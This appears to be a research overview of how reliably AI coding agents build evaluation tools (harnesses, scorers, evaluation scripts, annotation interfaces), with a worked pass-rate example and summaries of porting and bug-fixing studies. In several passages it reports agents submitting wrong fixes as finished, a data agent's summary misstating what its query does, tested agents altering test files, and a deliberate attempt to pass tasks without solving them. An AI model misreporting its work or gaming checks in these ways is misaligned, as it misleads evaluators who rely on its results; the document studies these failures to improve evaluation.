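# How reliably AI coding agents build evaluation and data-labelling tools

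## Evaluation and labelling tools and what makes one reliable

An evaluation tests an AI system by giving it a set of tasks. A person or a program judges each attempt, and the result is a number, most often the share of tasks that the system passed. That number depends on a good deal of ordinary software. One program runs the system and stores what happened, another shows the stored results to the people who judge them, and a third counts the judgements. An error in any of these programs can make the number wrong, even when the people who use them are careful.

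Evaluators can now hand much of this programming to a coding agent, a language model that works through a programming task in many steps, reading and editing files and running commands. Makers of evaluation software plan for this. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an open-source framework for writing and running evaluations, has documentation formatted for language models, and its users can install a plugin that teaches coding agents to monitor running evaluations, read the logs and analyse the results.

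A tool error is a mistake in the measuring software, as opposed to a mistake by the system under test. The two are hard to tell apart in a result because both change the same pass rate.

### A running example

Suppose a company has to choose between two customer-service systems, A and B. It gives both the same 200 tasks, such as changing a delivery date or refunding a double charge. Each run leaves a trace, the stored sequence of messages and actions from that run, so the company ends up with 400 traces. They sit in a JSON Lines file, a text file in which every line is one record: a single item of structured data, here an identifier, the messages and some metadata about the run. One line might read:

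```json
{"trace_id": "B-017", "system": "B", "task_id": 17, "status": "crashed", "messages": [{"author": "customer", "text": "I was charged twice for order 5521."}]}
```

This record is short because B crashed before it replied. The record of a finished run has a longer list of messages that includes the system's actions (looking up the order, issuing the refund).

Two human annotators each read the finished traces and label every one pass or fail. When they fail a trace, they also mark the passage that caused the failure, such as a promise that company policy forbids. If their labels differ, they discuss the trace and agree on one label. The labels go into a second file, and a script matches them to the traces and reports each system's pass rate.

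A careful hand count gives 118 passes for A and 112 for B. Twenty of B's runs crashed and have no label. The natural reading of "pass rate" counts these crashes as failures, because a customer whose request ended in a crash got no service. On that reading, A passes 118 of 200 runs (59.0%) and B passes 112 of 200 (56.0%). A script that divides by the number of labels instead reports 112 of 180 (62.2%) for B, which puts B ahead.

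That script's error is a silent failure: the script runs to the end and prints a plausible but wrong figure without raising an exception (the signal a program gives when it stops to report a problem). An evaluator could defend leaving the crashes out, say because the company's own test server caused them, and 62.2% would then be the share of only the tasks that didn't crash. The figure is misleading if the company takes it to be the share of all 200 tasks.

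### What the coding agent writes at each link

The first link is the harness, the software that runs the evaluated system on each task, triggers the scorer and stores the results. "Harness" can also mean the software that lets a model act as an agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, calls the first an "evaluation harness" and the second an "agent harness". A coding agent that writes an evaluation harness has to make many small decisions that its instructions may not cover, such as whether to retry a run that fails halfway, store the partial trace, or store nothing. The company's harness stored a partial trace with the status "crashed", so every later step has to handle incomplete traces.

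The agent also writes conversion code, because data rarely arrive in the format the next program needs. Inspect's tutorial gives a typical example using HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. HellaSwag stores the correct answer as an integer, but Inspect uses a letter, so one line of arithmetic turns 0 into A and 1 into B. If that line is off by one, the scorer compares every answer with the wrong letter.

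The annotation interface is the page or program in which a person reads a record and enters a label. The agent writes code that loads the traces, lays out the messages legibly, offers the two buttons, and lets the annotator select text with the mouse. It also writes the code behind the interface that saves each label with its trace's identifier and the start and end of the marked passage. If this code saves a label under the neighbouring trace's identifier, the label still looks valid.

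The scorer is the part of an evaluation that assigns a score to one output, by rule, test or model judgement. In the example the two annotators do this work themselves. Anthropic calls scorers graders and sorts them into code, models and humans. Code is cheap and repeatable but tends to reject correct answers in an unexpected form, models can handle free text but need calibration against people, and people are slow and expensive. Many evaluators therefore label a sample by hand and automate the rest. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which brings together nine countries and the European Union, recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. This makes the annotation interface more important than it looks, because an interface that corrupts the human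 labels also corrupts the evidence that the automatic scorer works.

Then the agent writes the evaluation script, which loads records and labels, applies a scorer if there is one, and reports aggregate results. Its central operation is usually a join, which matches the rows of two files by a shared identifier. The join determines what happens to a trace without a label, and the next line of code determines what the script divides by. People then write the final claim themselves, such as "B handles customer requests better than A", and may never have looked at how the number behind it was produced.

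In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) describes a benchmark score as the output of a pipeline and argues that losses at each stage multiply. If task generation loses 30% of the valid signal, simulation 20% and judging 25%, then at most 42% remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban presents this as a heuristic with illustrative percentages, and could not quantify the judging loss for any of the five benchmark configurations examined. The heuristic is a reason to check every stage, but it does not estimate how much signal any real evaluation loses.

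### Consistency and validity

People call a tool reliable when they can trust it. In measurement theory, the branch of social science that studies how to turn concepts into numbers, "reliable" more narrowly describes a procedure that gives the same result when repeated. "Consistent" is a less confusing word for this. A tool is valid if it measures what its users claim it measures.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) connects the two properties with two kinds of error. Random errors, which differ from one repetition to the next, reduce consistency, while systematic errors, which push every repetition the same way, reduce validity. The paper also describes four levels that lead from an idea to a number. In the running example, these are a loose background concept (good customer service), a precise version of it (the system resolves the request within company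 policy), a procedure for scoring it, and the scores. A coding agent works mostly at the step from the second level to the third. It has to write file operations that carry out an instruction such as "report the pass rate for each system", which doesn't mention the crashes.

The script that divides by labels is perfectly consistent and would print 62.2% on each of a hundred runs over the same files, but consistency is no evidence of validity. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) goes slightly too far in calling the two independent, since a script that printed a new pass rate on every run over the same files could hardly be measuring anything.

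Real scorers have failed in this way. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of agents, partly because a grader marked "96.12" wrong when the expected answer was "96.124991…". That grader would have rejected the answer on every repetition. The score rose to 95% after a researcher fixed the problems and gave the model a less constrained agent harness. The researcher also fixed ambiguous task descriptions and tasks whose results varied by chance, so it is unknown how much of the 53-point gain came from correcting the grader. Anthropic does not report whether a person or a coding agent wrote the grader, and most published cases of faulty evaluation tools also omit this information.

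Agreement between annotators is a form of consistency too, and evaluators lean on it heavily. For two fixed annotators who both label every item with a category, the suitable statistic according to Caban is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose both annotators pass 60% of the traces. By chance, they would both pass 36% of them and both fail 16%, so p_e is 0.52. If they agree on 90%, kappa is 0.38 / 0.48, or about 0.79. For comparison, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, had two people independently label 200 agent traces for twelve kinds of failure, and report a pooled kappa of 0.66.

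A high kappa shows that two annotators agree, but Caban stresses that raters can agree perfectly on a distorted input. An annotation interface can cause that distortion. Anthropic's guide distinguishes what a system writes from the outcome. A flight-booking agent, for example, may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. If an interface shows an agent's messages but not its actions, both annotators will pass a trace in which the agent promised a refund and never issued it, and their agreement will be high.

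Matching results also may not confirm that a script is correct when the same coding agent has written it several times, because the agent can repeat a mistake. Mehta gave four models 50 bug-fixing tasks from established Python projects, with five runs on each. On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a fix in all five runs and none passed the project's tests. The five failed fixes for a task resembled one another far more than fixes for unrelated tasks did, and Mehta concludes that the agent repeats one misreading. That comparison overstates the support for this conclusion, because two fixes for the same bug touch the same code and would look alike anyway. Still, random slips are unlikely to explain five failures out of five on so many tasks. Mehta's agents did similar work, but they repaired libraries and did not build evaluation tools.

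### Why a wrong result is hard to recognise

Testing a program requires a way to tell whether its output is correct, which software testers call an oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, illustrates the easy case with a leap-year function, where the right answers are known and a test can list them. For most real programs, the right answers are not known beforehand and are hard to work out by hand, which is called the oracle problem. An earlier review, *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), attributes the problem in research code mainly to programs that people write to find unknown answers and programs whose calculations are too complex to check.

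An evaluation script is a program of the first sort, because the company would not need it if it already knew that A passes 118 tasks. The running example has a right answer to compare with only because a patient person can count 400 traces. This is not practical for larger evaluations. Shi and colleagues went from 200 hand-labelled traces to a total of 6,028 by using a language model to judge the rest.

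Testers have partial substitutes for an oracle, and most of them carry over:

- A known-answer test runs the script on a small input whose correct result somebody worked out by hand beforehand, say ten traces with two crashes.
- An assertion states a condition that any correct output must meet. For each system, passes, fails and unlabelled runs must add up to 200.
- A metamorphic relation compares two related runs. Shuffling the lines of the trace file should leave both pass rates unchanged.
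- Differential testing gives the same input to two programs that ought to agree, and treats a disagreement as a possible bug.

A parity experiment runs the same system through an original evaluation and its port (a version rewritten for other software) and compares the scores. Shi and colleagues did this when they moved more than 80 benchmarks into one framework, using the same agent, model and execution settings for both versions. This check isn't possible for a tool that a coding agent has just written for one company's traces, because there is no original to compare it with.

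People run these checks only when they suspect something is wrong, and a silent failure gives them little reason to. Almost any pass rate between 0 and 100% is believable for a system that nobody has measured before. Chehbouni and colleagues list the plausibility of results as face validity, one of seven aspects of validity, and a silent failure has it by definition. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026), which examines two public leaderboards, gives the most common example. A grader that skips a run returns a zero, which looks like a failure by the system.

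Studies of agents that analyse data, another task close to evaluation scripting, show that such results are common. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examines 580 runs in which a data-analysis agent had scored zero, and finds that 405 of them (69.8%) had delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a problem. Because the sample contains only failed runs, the percentage does not measure how often agents fail overall. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives examples of the errors: a database query that groups by the wrong column, a missing filter, and an explanation stating that the analysis excludes trial accounts when the query includes them. The last example should worry anyone who checks an agent's work by reading its summary, because a coding agent could likewise report that its script counts crashed runs as failures when the code drops them.

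Reading the code is of limited help, because each part may be correct. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of eight weeks of incidents in one working agent system, found that the longest-lasting silent failures occurred where simple, correct components connect. Liu reaches the same view from evaluation software, whose authorship is again unknown, and adds that reviewing any single component would probably have revealed no fault. The failure in the running example also comes from combining two reasonable steps. Writing no label for a crashed run makes sense because the annotators have nothing to judge, and dividing passes by the number of labels makes sense if every run has one.

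As an easy remedy for this problem, Liu proposes publishing the graded fraction, the share of runs on which the scorer actually ran. It is 200 of 200 for A and 180 of 200 for B. If the report for B read "62.2%, graded 90%", readers would at least have a reason to ask about the other 20 runs. Publishing the fraction would not help with a label attached to the wrong trace.

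## How often coding agents build them correctly

To measure directly how often coding agents build these tools correctly, researchers would need to give several agents and several programmers the same brief, such as the 400 traces and the question of which customer-service system is better, and compare each reported pass rate with a careful hand count. None of the five closest studies does this or tests an annotation interface. Three cover benchmarks that agents helped to port or draft. These are evaluation tools, but other agents or people corrected the work along the way, so the results apply to corrected tools. The other two studies count how often agents submit wrong code as finished, but in ordinary software projects.

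### Agents that port a scorer

Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, come closest to measuring this. They built SplitBench, a framework for scoring coding agents, and had other coding agents move two existing benchmarks into it. The benchmarks were Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks that an agent solves at a command line, and DeepSWE v1.1, which has 113 longer programming tasks in existing software projects. SplitBench keeps the expected answers away from the place where the tested agent's code runs, so moving a benchmark into it usually requires splitting each test in two.

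One DeepSWE task, for example, asks the tested agent to extend a small scripting language so that the expression `"abcdef"[::2]`, which picks every second letter, returns "ace". In the original benchmark, a single test runs the expression and checks the result. In the port, one program runs the expression and records the result, and a separate scorer compares it with "ace". The task has 12 tests with 109 inputs. Its port needed 301 lines of code to run them and 259 to judge the results, which is about the size of a modest evaluation script.

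A converter agent wrote each port, and a separate reviewer agent looked for faults. Both were Claude Opus 5.5. The converter had to keep the original test cases and conditions exactly, and record any remaining differences in writing. The reviewer checked nine points, including whether the new scorer counted the same way as the original. The converter then fixed the faults the reviewer found, and they repeated this process until the reviewer approved the port, usually after two rounds.

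Houlamy and colleagues also required each port to pass a set of known-answer tests. The benchmark's own reference solution had to pass both scorers, an unchanged project had to fail both, and plausible wrong solutions had to get the same result from both.

The agents ported 180 of the 202 tasks, but this does not measure how often they program correctly, because none of the other 22 tasks is classed as a failed attempt to write a port. Fourteen of the 22 needed something that SplitBench deliberately does not support: special system privileges or paths (five tasks), a speed target (four), a running program as the result (three), or a result outside the files that SplitBench collects (two). Four more were too large for the format, one needed a bigger machine, and a safety classifier stopped the converter on another. In the last two, the benchmark's reference solution failed the benchmark's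 own tests.

The reviewer's findings are more informative about first drafts. It returned findings on 173 of the 180 ports, so only seven drafts (4%) went through without comment. Most findings concerned either the written record of differences or scoring that was stricter or more lenient than the original. Houlamy and colleagues do not separate the two, so 173 should not be read as the number of drafts that would have reported wrong scores. In 67 ports, at least one finding was a security problem. In one draft, a number reported by the tested program determined how much memory the scorer reserved, so a huge number could have exhausted the machine's memory.

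### How well the finished ports agree with the originals

To test the finished ports, Houlamy and colleagues had two agents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol, attempt every task twice in the original benchmark and twice in SplitBench. They then scored each attempt again with the other benchmark's scorer, using a copy of the files it left behind. Because both scorers ran on the same files, luck in solving the task could not explain a difference between the two scores.

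The scorers agreed on 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. Roughly 73% of attempts passed, and two scorers with that pass rate would agree about 60% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa is therefore around 0.97, which is very high.

The 18 disagreements occurred in eight tasks, and Houlamy and colleagues traced none of them to an error in a port. In five disagreements, the original scorer was wrong because it counted crashed tests as passes. In another twelve, the tested agent had changed or added test files. The original scorer ran those files, while the port replaced them with the benchmark's own. The last disagreement involved a program whose result depended on timing.

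The 98.7% agreement figure covers only attempts that both scorers scored. Seven attempts dropped out of the comparison because two ports wrongly rejected files that contained symbolic links (pointers to other files). If those seven count as disagreements, agreement falls to 98.2%. The change is small here, but the ports' error would have stayed hidden if Houlamy and colleagues had not looked into the missing comparisons. System B's crashes similarly drop out of the pass rate when the script divides by the number of labels.

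Two more faulty ports turned up later, when another agent deliberately tried to pass tasks without solving them. The port of a package-server task does not score the server that the tested agent set up. In a chess task, a comment in the scorer's code gives the expected answer. The reviewer had approved both ports, and the comparison of verdicts had not revealed either fault. It could hardly have revealed the leaked answer, since a leak does not change the verdict on an honest attempt.

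Houlamy and colleagues write that a careful reader would have noticed both errors. They recommend that a person review each port unless someone runs a similar campaign against it. The known errors affect at most four of the 180 finished ports, about 2%, though there may be undiscovered errors.

These results are better than an evaluator should expect from an agent building a new tool. The converter had a working scorer to copy, and its developers' tests determined what counted as correct. The agents also had less to rewrite than the total suggests, because 87 of the 112 DeepSWE ports keep the original scoring method for regression tests, which check that old features still work. People also wrote the prompts and changed the conversion rules whenever a port involved a case the rules did not cover.

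At public prices, the median port cost about $10 and took just under two hours of agent time. The total was about $3,000 and the mean was closer to $17, so some ports cost far more than the median. These figures exclude the agents that coordinated the work, revisions after a rule change, and the researchers' time.

### Ports that people review

Shi and colleagues relied much more on people when they ported more than 80 benchmarks into Harbor, the framework whose task format Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE also use. A contributor first divides the benchmark into instructions, an environment, tests and reference solutions. They then rebuild the environment, connect the scoring code, check that the reference solutions pass, and run a parity experiment.

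Coding agents helped with this. The project wrote them a tutorial made up of prompts, along with reusable instructions for creating a port. However, Shi and colleagues do not report what share of the code the agents wrote when they describe the workflow. Their results therefore concern evaluation tools written partly by people and partly by agents, and cannot be used to calculate a success rate for agents.

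Each port goes through three stages of review:

- A bot checks the code style, the format, the documentation, and whether a successful run of the reference solutions exists.
- One to three trained reviewers check that the port is faithful to the original, that the environment can be rebuilt, and that the parity results hold up.
- The team lead approves the less routine decisions, such as which tasks to include in the parity experiment.

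The reviews produced over 10,000 comments, or roughly 120 per benchmark. This count indicates how much work the reviewers did, but not how many faults they found or missed.

### What a parity experiment can detect

In their parity experiments, Shi and colleagues normally run the original benchmark and the port three times each and compare the two mean scores. Since an agent's score varies from run to run, they also calculate the standard error of each mean:

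SE = s / √k

Here k is the number of runs and s is the standard deviation of their scores. A port passes if the two means differ by no more than expected from their standard errors. If it fails, the contributor debugs it and runs the experiment again.

Suppose the original gives 58%, 60% and 62% in three runs, and the port gives 56%, 58% and 60%. The means are 60% and 58%, each with a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.2² + 1.2²), or about 1.6 points. The two-point gap could easily be chance, so the port passes. But a scorer that wrongly fails one task in fifty could also produce that gap. Even a three-point gap, the size of A's lead over B in the running example, would be within two standard errors.

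Parity experiments of this kind are therefore good at finding large errors but poor at finding small ones. More runs would help. So would having both scorers read the same stored attempts, as Houlamy and colleagues did, because the scorers should then give the same verdict every time. In their results, GPT 6.1 Sol passed 142 tasks in both runs of the original benchmarks but 140 and then 134 in SplitBench, although the scorers almost always agreed on the same files. Houlamy and colleagues note that SplitBench restricts the tested agent more, for example by switching off web search, which can make it fail a task it would otherwise pass. Scores from fresh attempts combine the effect of these restrictions with luck and any scoring error.

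The choice of tasks also limits what a parity experiment can detect. Shi and colleagues used the full benchmark where they could, but some benchmarks were too large or expensive to run several times. They compared only 10 of the 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, and the first 50 of the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. For some other benchmarks, they compared the original with an older port and the older port with the new one, so two small deviations in the same direction could add up unnoticed.

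One fault got past all of these checks. GAIA2 tests agents in simulated applications where events happen while the agent works. The reference solutions passed all 800 tasks in the port, and the parity experiment covered 100 of them. Human reviewers later examined the hardest tasks from many benchmarks, including four from GAIA2. In all four of those tasks, the port never triggered the events that the scorer was waiting for, so every attempt timed out no matter what the agent did.

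A likely reason is that the port has two modes. The reference solutions and the parity experiment used the mode for GAIA2's own agent, while the later evaluation used command-line agents, which need the other mode. If so, the checks were sound but tested a different part of the program. The four tasks reached the reviewers because leading models kept failing them, and capable models also fail hard tasks, so the fault looked like difficulty.

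### Faults in the original benchmarks

Most of the defects that Shi and colleagues describe were in the original benchmarks. The published evaluation script of DA-Code, a data-science benchmark, needed eleven corrections before it gave full marks to the benchmark's own correct outputs. SWT-Bench, in which agents write tests that reproduce bugs, uses a search pattern to read its list of relevant tests. On nine tasks the pattern returned an empty list, so the correct solution scored zero. The scorer of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects, silently rejected correct solutions that did not end with a newline character.

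The reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken, across more than 30 benchmarks. That share overestimates how many tasks are broken in whole benchmarks, because the candidates were tasks on which three leading models succeeded in at most a third of their attempts, and broken tasks are more common in such a group. It is still a reason not to assume that human programmers build these tools correctly. Shi and colleagues do not identify who or what wrote the faulty code, but these were published benchmarks that other researchers relied on. An error in an agent-built scorer is therefore weak evidence that a programmer would have done better.

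### Tests that agents draft from scratch

Porting doesn't show whether agents can decide what to test. In *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents more of that work when they built PRDBench, a benchmark of 50 Python projects. Models started from a short task, such as a student's final project, and drafted a requirements document, a skeleton of the program, and the criteria for judging a finished version. The benchmark has 1,258 such criteria.

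Annotators then ran the tests and checked whether the expected outputs matched the requirements. They sent any faults back to the agent, which revised its work, and repeated this until none remained. The annotators needed only undergraduate-level knowledge of software engineering and about eight hours per project. They did not have to write tests or correct code themselves.

This is good evidence that the division of labour is practical, but it doesn't provide an error rate for the drafts. Fu and colleagues wanted rigorous and complex tasks, so they kept only those that went through at least five rounds of inspection and revision. This excluded any draft that an agent got right sooner, so the remaining 50 tasks cannot show how many rounds a typical draft needs.

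The criteria can also let an inspector overlook large errors. One PRDBench project calculates the best site for a logistics centre that serves restaurants in the Chinese province of Anhui. A test checks that the site lies between 115 and 120 degrees longitude and 30 and 35 degrees latitude. That area is about 500 kilometres across, so a badly miscalculated site could pass, and an annotator who runs the test would see a sensible-looking range. The same problem would arise if an agent tested an evaluation script by checking that the pass rate lies between 0 and 100%.

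### Wrong code submitted as finished

In the studies of porting and drafting, someone or something sent faulty work back. An evaluator who simply accepts the agent's first finished version needs to know how often that version is wrong. The best figures come from general programming. In Mehta's bug-fixing experiment, with 250 runs per model, every model submitted many more fixes than passed the project's tests:

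| Model | Runs with a submitted fix | Runs with a fix that passed | Tasks with five submitted fixes and no pass (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

Submitting a fix is weak evidence that it works. Gemini submitted the fewest fixes, yet more of its runs passed than GPT-5's. Gemini gave up in some of its failed runs, whereas GPT-5 submitted a fix every time. For someone waiting for a pass rate, an agent that gives up is more useful than one that delivers a wrong script, because the failure is visible.

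Two simple instructions barely changed success rates. When Mehta told the models to explain their understanding of the bug before editing, GPT-5's success rate went from 44.4% to 46.0% and Claude's from 65.2% to 64.8%. When GPT-5 was told to write a failing test first, its success rate was 44.0%, though the number of tasks it got wrong all five times fell from 19 to 16.

Mehta also gave the agents bug reports for bugs that were already fixed. The agents edited the correct code in 60 to 90% of runs, depending on the model. An agent asked to find the mistake in a correct evaluation script could therefore change the script.

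These rates may overstate the agents' errors somewhat. Eight of the 50 tasks were not solved by any model in any run, which Mehta attributes to bug reports whose obvious reading is wrong. Another possible cause is that the tests may require something the bug report does not mention. Shi and colleagues found this problem in a SWE-Bench Pro task, where the tests required log-message wording that the instructions never specified. The models tested are also no longer the strongest available.

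### Longer projects and newer models

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten more recent models on longer projects. They took 280 sequences of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request started a new conversation, and the agent continued from the code it had left after the previous request. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agent never saw the results.

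On requests taken one at a time, the agents succeeded 95% of the time on average. Within the sequences, where earlier mistakes stay in the code, they did much worse:

| Model | Requests completed within sequences | Sequences with all tests passing at the end | Sequences with no failure at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8% | 61.6% | 50.5% |
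| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2% | 53.2% | 38.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2% | 51.5% | 38.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.0% | 51.2% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73.9% | 51.1% | 40.9% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 74.2% | 50.3% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 71.8% | 45.2% | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.8% | 44.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 39.2% | 27.5% |

The figures in the last column are roughly what we would expect if each request succeeded or failed independently. An agent that succeeds on 95% of independent requests completes 20 in a row 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and the average in the table is just under 40%. On average, a higher share of sequences, 51%, end with all tests passing, because the agents sometimes repair an earlier mistake while working on something else.

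The same multiplication applies to the parts of an evaluation. If an agent had a 95% chance of getting each of five parts right (harness, conversion code, annotation interface, scorer and evaluation script), it would get all five right 77% of the time. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether one of these parts is as hard as one of Cuadron and Gupta's requests.

The illustration also assumes that mistakes are independent, but in these experiments earlier failures made later ones more likely. When all the requests behind the existing code had succeeded, the models completed 91 to 97% of new requests. When three or more had failed, they completed 61 to 83%. Part of the drop occurs because difficult requests tend to follow one another, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the agent started from the developers' correct code. As long as the earlier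 work had passed its tests, agents did almost as well on their own code as on the developers' code, with an average gap of one percentage point.

It is unclear whether agents would do better or worse on evaluation tools. Nearly every model failed most often by breaking a feature unrelated to the request. This should happen less often with a new 200-line script, which has few existing features to break. But Cuadron and Gupta's requests were unusually precise. Models wrote them from the hidden tests, and models from three families had to approve the wording. The company's request for two pass rates leaves far more for the agent to decide. However, no person reviewed Cuadron and Gupta's requests, so some recorded failures may come from faulty instructions.

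### Whether a second agent can find the mistakes

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether an evaluator could use another agent to check the work. They showed ten models finished implementations, half of them correct, and asked for a verdict. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Seven accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones.

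This seems to conflict with Houlamy and colleagues' study, in which the reviewer found something to correct in nearly every port. But that reviewer had an original scorer to compare the port with and a detailed list of points to check, and known-answer tests backed up its judgement. Houlamy and colleagues also did not measure how many of its findings were mistaken. A reviewer that objects to almost everything will object to most faulty drafts too, so the 173 ports with findings do not show that it could tell good code from bad.

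Reliable outside feedback helped more. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed and allowed them one attempt at a repair. The share of sequences that ended with all tests passing rose from 51% to 59%, but the repairs also increased the share in which a working feature broke at some point, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

In a further test with GPT-5.6-sol and Kimi K3, telling the models once which tests had failed helped as much as about three rounds of telling them only that their work was rejected. For the company's script, this suggests that "B's total is 180 but should be 200" would be a more useful correction than "the result is wrong", though someone has to count B's runs before writing it.

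## Building the annotation interface

An evaluator can lower the risk of a mistake by giving the agent less to write. An annotation interface can require anything from a short configuration file for an existing labelling platform, which already stores and exports labels, to a complete web application. The people who make and use these tools describe how each approach works but report no error rates for the interfaces that agents build. The best evidence about errors comes from other web applications that agents or models wrote.

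### How much the agent writes

The smallest job in building an annotation interface is writing a configuration file. Label Studio, an annotation platform from the vendor HumanSignal, lets users define a labelling project in XML, a text format made of nested tags. HumanSignal's *Skills overview* describes a package of instructions and scripts that a coding agent uses to write this XML from a plain English description. The agent checks the draft's structure with the scripts, then tests the draft against the evaluator's own copy of Label Studio. It shows the evaluator the draft, a sample task and the assumptions it made, and creates the project only after the evaluator approves.

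Potato, a free open-source platform, uses configuration files in another text format, YAML. *Potato 2.0* (Jurgens, Chen and Iyer, 2026) presents it as a tool for 39 kinds of annotation task. It can also read the traces of AI agents. Its documentation offers coding agents a schema that lists every valid setting in a form a program can check. The maintainers generate the schema from the running code, which should keep it up to date. Evaluators can also preview a configuration without starting the server.

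These checks catch misspelt settings and missing tags, but they can't catch a valid configuration that does the wrong thing. If the company wants annotators to see each system's actions and the agent's file displays only the messages, the file will pass every check. The evaluator might notice the missing actions in the sample task if the sample is a trace in which the actions matter.

Some tasks need a screen that Label Studio's built-in tags can't produce. For these, HumanSignal's *create-interface-skill* has the agent write the screen in JSX, a mixture of JavaScript and HTML-like tags. This works only in the Enterprise edition. The platform still handles submission, but the agent writes one function, `getResults`, that turns the annotator's marks into the results that the platform saves, and another that turns saved results back into marks.

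Automatic checks confirm that the file has the required parts and that its functions match the declared output format. The evaluator can also choose to add scripted interactions that run in a browser. Having the required parts doesn't guarantee that an interface works. HumanSignal's starting template has them all, but its `getResults` returns an empty list, so an interface that kept this function unchanged would save no labels.

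A third option is to build a separate web page that stores its data in an existing service. *Vibe Coding a Custom Annotation UI* (Abdallah, 2025), a guide published by the vendor of Langfuse, describes doing this in an afternoon with Langfuse, which already held the traces, the queue of items to review and the scores. Abdallah told v0, a tool that generates web pages, which fields Langfuse would return, and v0 built a working page with placeholder data. Claude Code, a coding agent, then connected the page to Langfuse. Abdallah reports that the page had no invented fields or mismatched types, but does not describe testing whether each score reached the right trace.

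Finally, the agent can write the whole application. hamel.dev's *Building Annotation Apps with FastHTML*, notes from a course on evaluating AI products, puts a working annotation app at about 80 lines in FastHTML, a Python web framework. No platform checks this code, but it is short enough for a person to read in full. The notes also mention that some developers find it hard to manage state in Streamlit, a more popular framework for simple data apps. State is the information that a program keeps between clicks, such as which trace is open.

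The choice determines which steps depend on new code:

| Step | Configuration file | Custom screen in a platform | Web page for a data service | Whole application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of records | Platform | Platform | Service keeps the queue, agent writes the navigation | Agent |
| Display | Platform shows the fields that the agent selects | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Input | Platform offers the options that the agent defines | Agent | Agent | Agent |
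| Saving | Platform | Agent converts the label, platform stores it | Agent sends the label, service stores it | Agent |
| Export | Platform | Platform | Service | Agent |

Practitioners mostly discuss convenience. According to the course notes on hamel.dev, building a tool now takes only a little longer than configuring an existing one. The notes recommend custom tools for unusual workflows and existing platforms for large, scattered teams. Abdallah advises against a custom page if there is only one reviewer or if the standard page displays the traces well. Husain and Shankar (2026) published *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, which includes instructions agents can use to build review interfaces, based on their course and their work with more than 50 companies. All of them have relevant experience, but they also sell tools or teaching, and none reports how often a custom interface corrupted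 a label. If both options take about the same time, the better argument for a platform is that many other people have already used its storage code.

### Read-only tools and tools that write data

A bug does much less harm in a tool that only displays data. In *Vibe coding case study*, Edward Yang (ezyang) describes building ScubaDuck, a web page for querying and charting a database, with about 150 prompts over three days of part-time work. Yang did not carefully review most of the code, and argues that this was acceptable because the page can't change the data, so the only harm a bug can do is stop someone from running the query they want.

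An early version of the page sent no request when a user set a filter and pressed the query button, so the user could have mistaken the rows already on the page for the filtered ones. The database was still intact, so the user could repeat the query and get the right answer once the page was fixed.

An annotation interface often saves the only copy of a person's judgement. If it overwrites a label or shows the annotator the wrong trace, fixing the code doesn't recover the judgement, and someone has to read the trace again. An evaluator can therefore reasonably let an agent experiment with the page layout while being much stricter about the code that saves labels. The layout still needs some care, because annotators base their labels on what the page shows them.

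### Selecting and ordering the records

An annotation interface needs a rule for choosing which traces to show. hamel.dev's *What makes a good custom interface for reviewing LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends giving priority to traces that automatic checks have flagged, and Husain and Shankar explain how to select diverse samples. Both methods are good for finding faults, but if the company labels only traces chosen in these ways, the pass rate won't represent all 200 tasks. An agent that follows such advice could build this selection into the interface without being asked.

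The order of the traces also matters, because annotators may become stricter or more lenient as they work. If the interface follows a file that lists all of A's traces before B's, this drift will look like a difference between the systems. Shuffling the traces once and storing the shuffled order avoids the problem.

Traces can also go missing. Data services usually return long lists in pages of perhaps 50 or 100 items. If the agent's code requests only the first page, annotators might label 100 of the 380 finished traces while the progress bar shows the job as complete. These selection and ordering failures are predictions based on how such software works, not documented cases.

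### What annotators see

Display errors are better documented, though in other kinds of application. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable, a commercial app builder, by having each build the same four web applications in four stages. It compared the results with expectations written beforehand and found 23 distinct failures. In all three versions of one application, an image gallery, clicking a thumbnail opened the wrong image.

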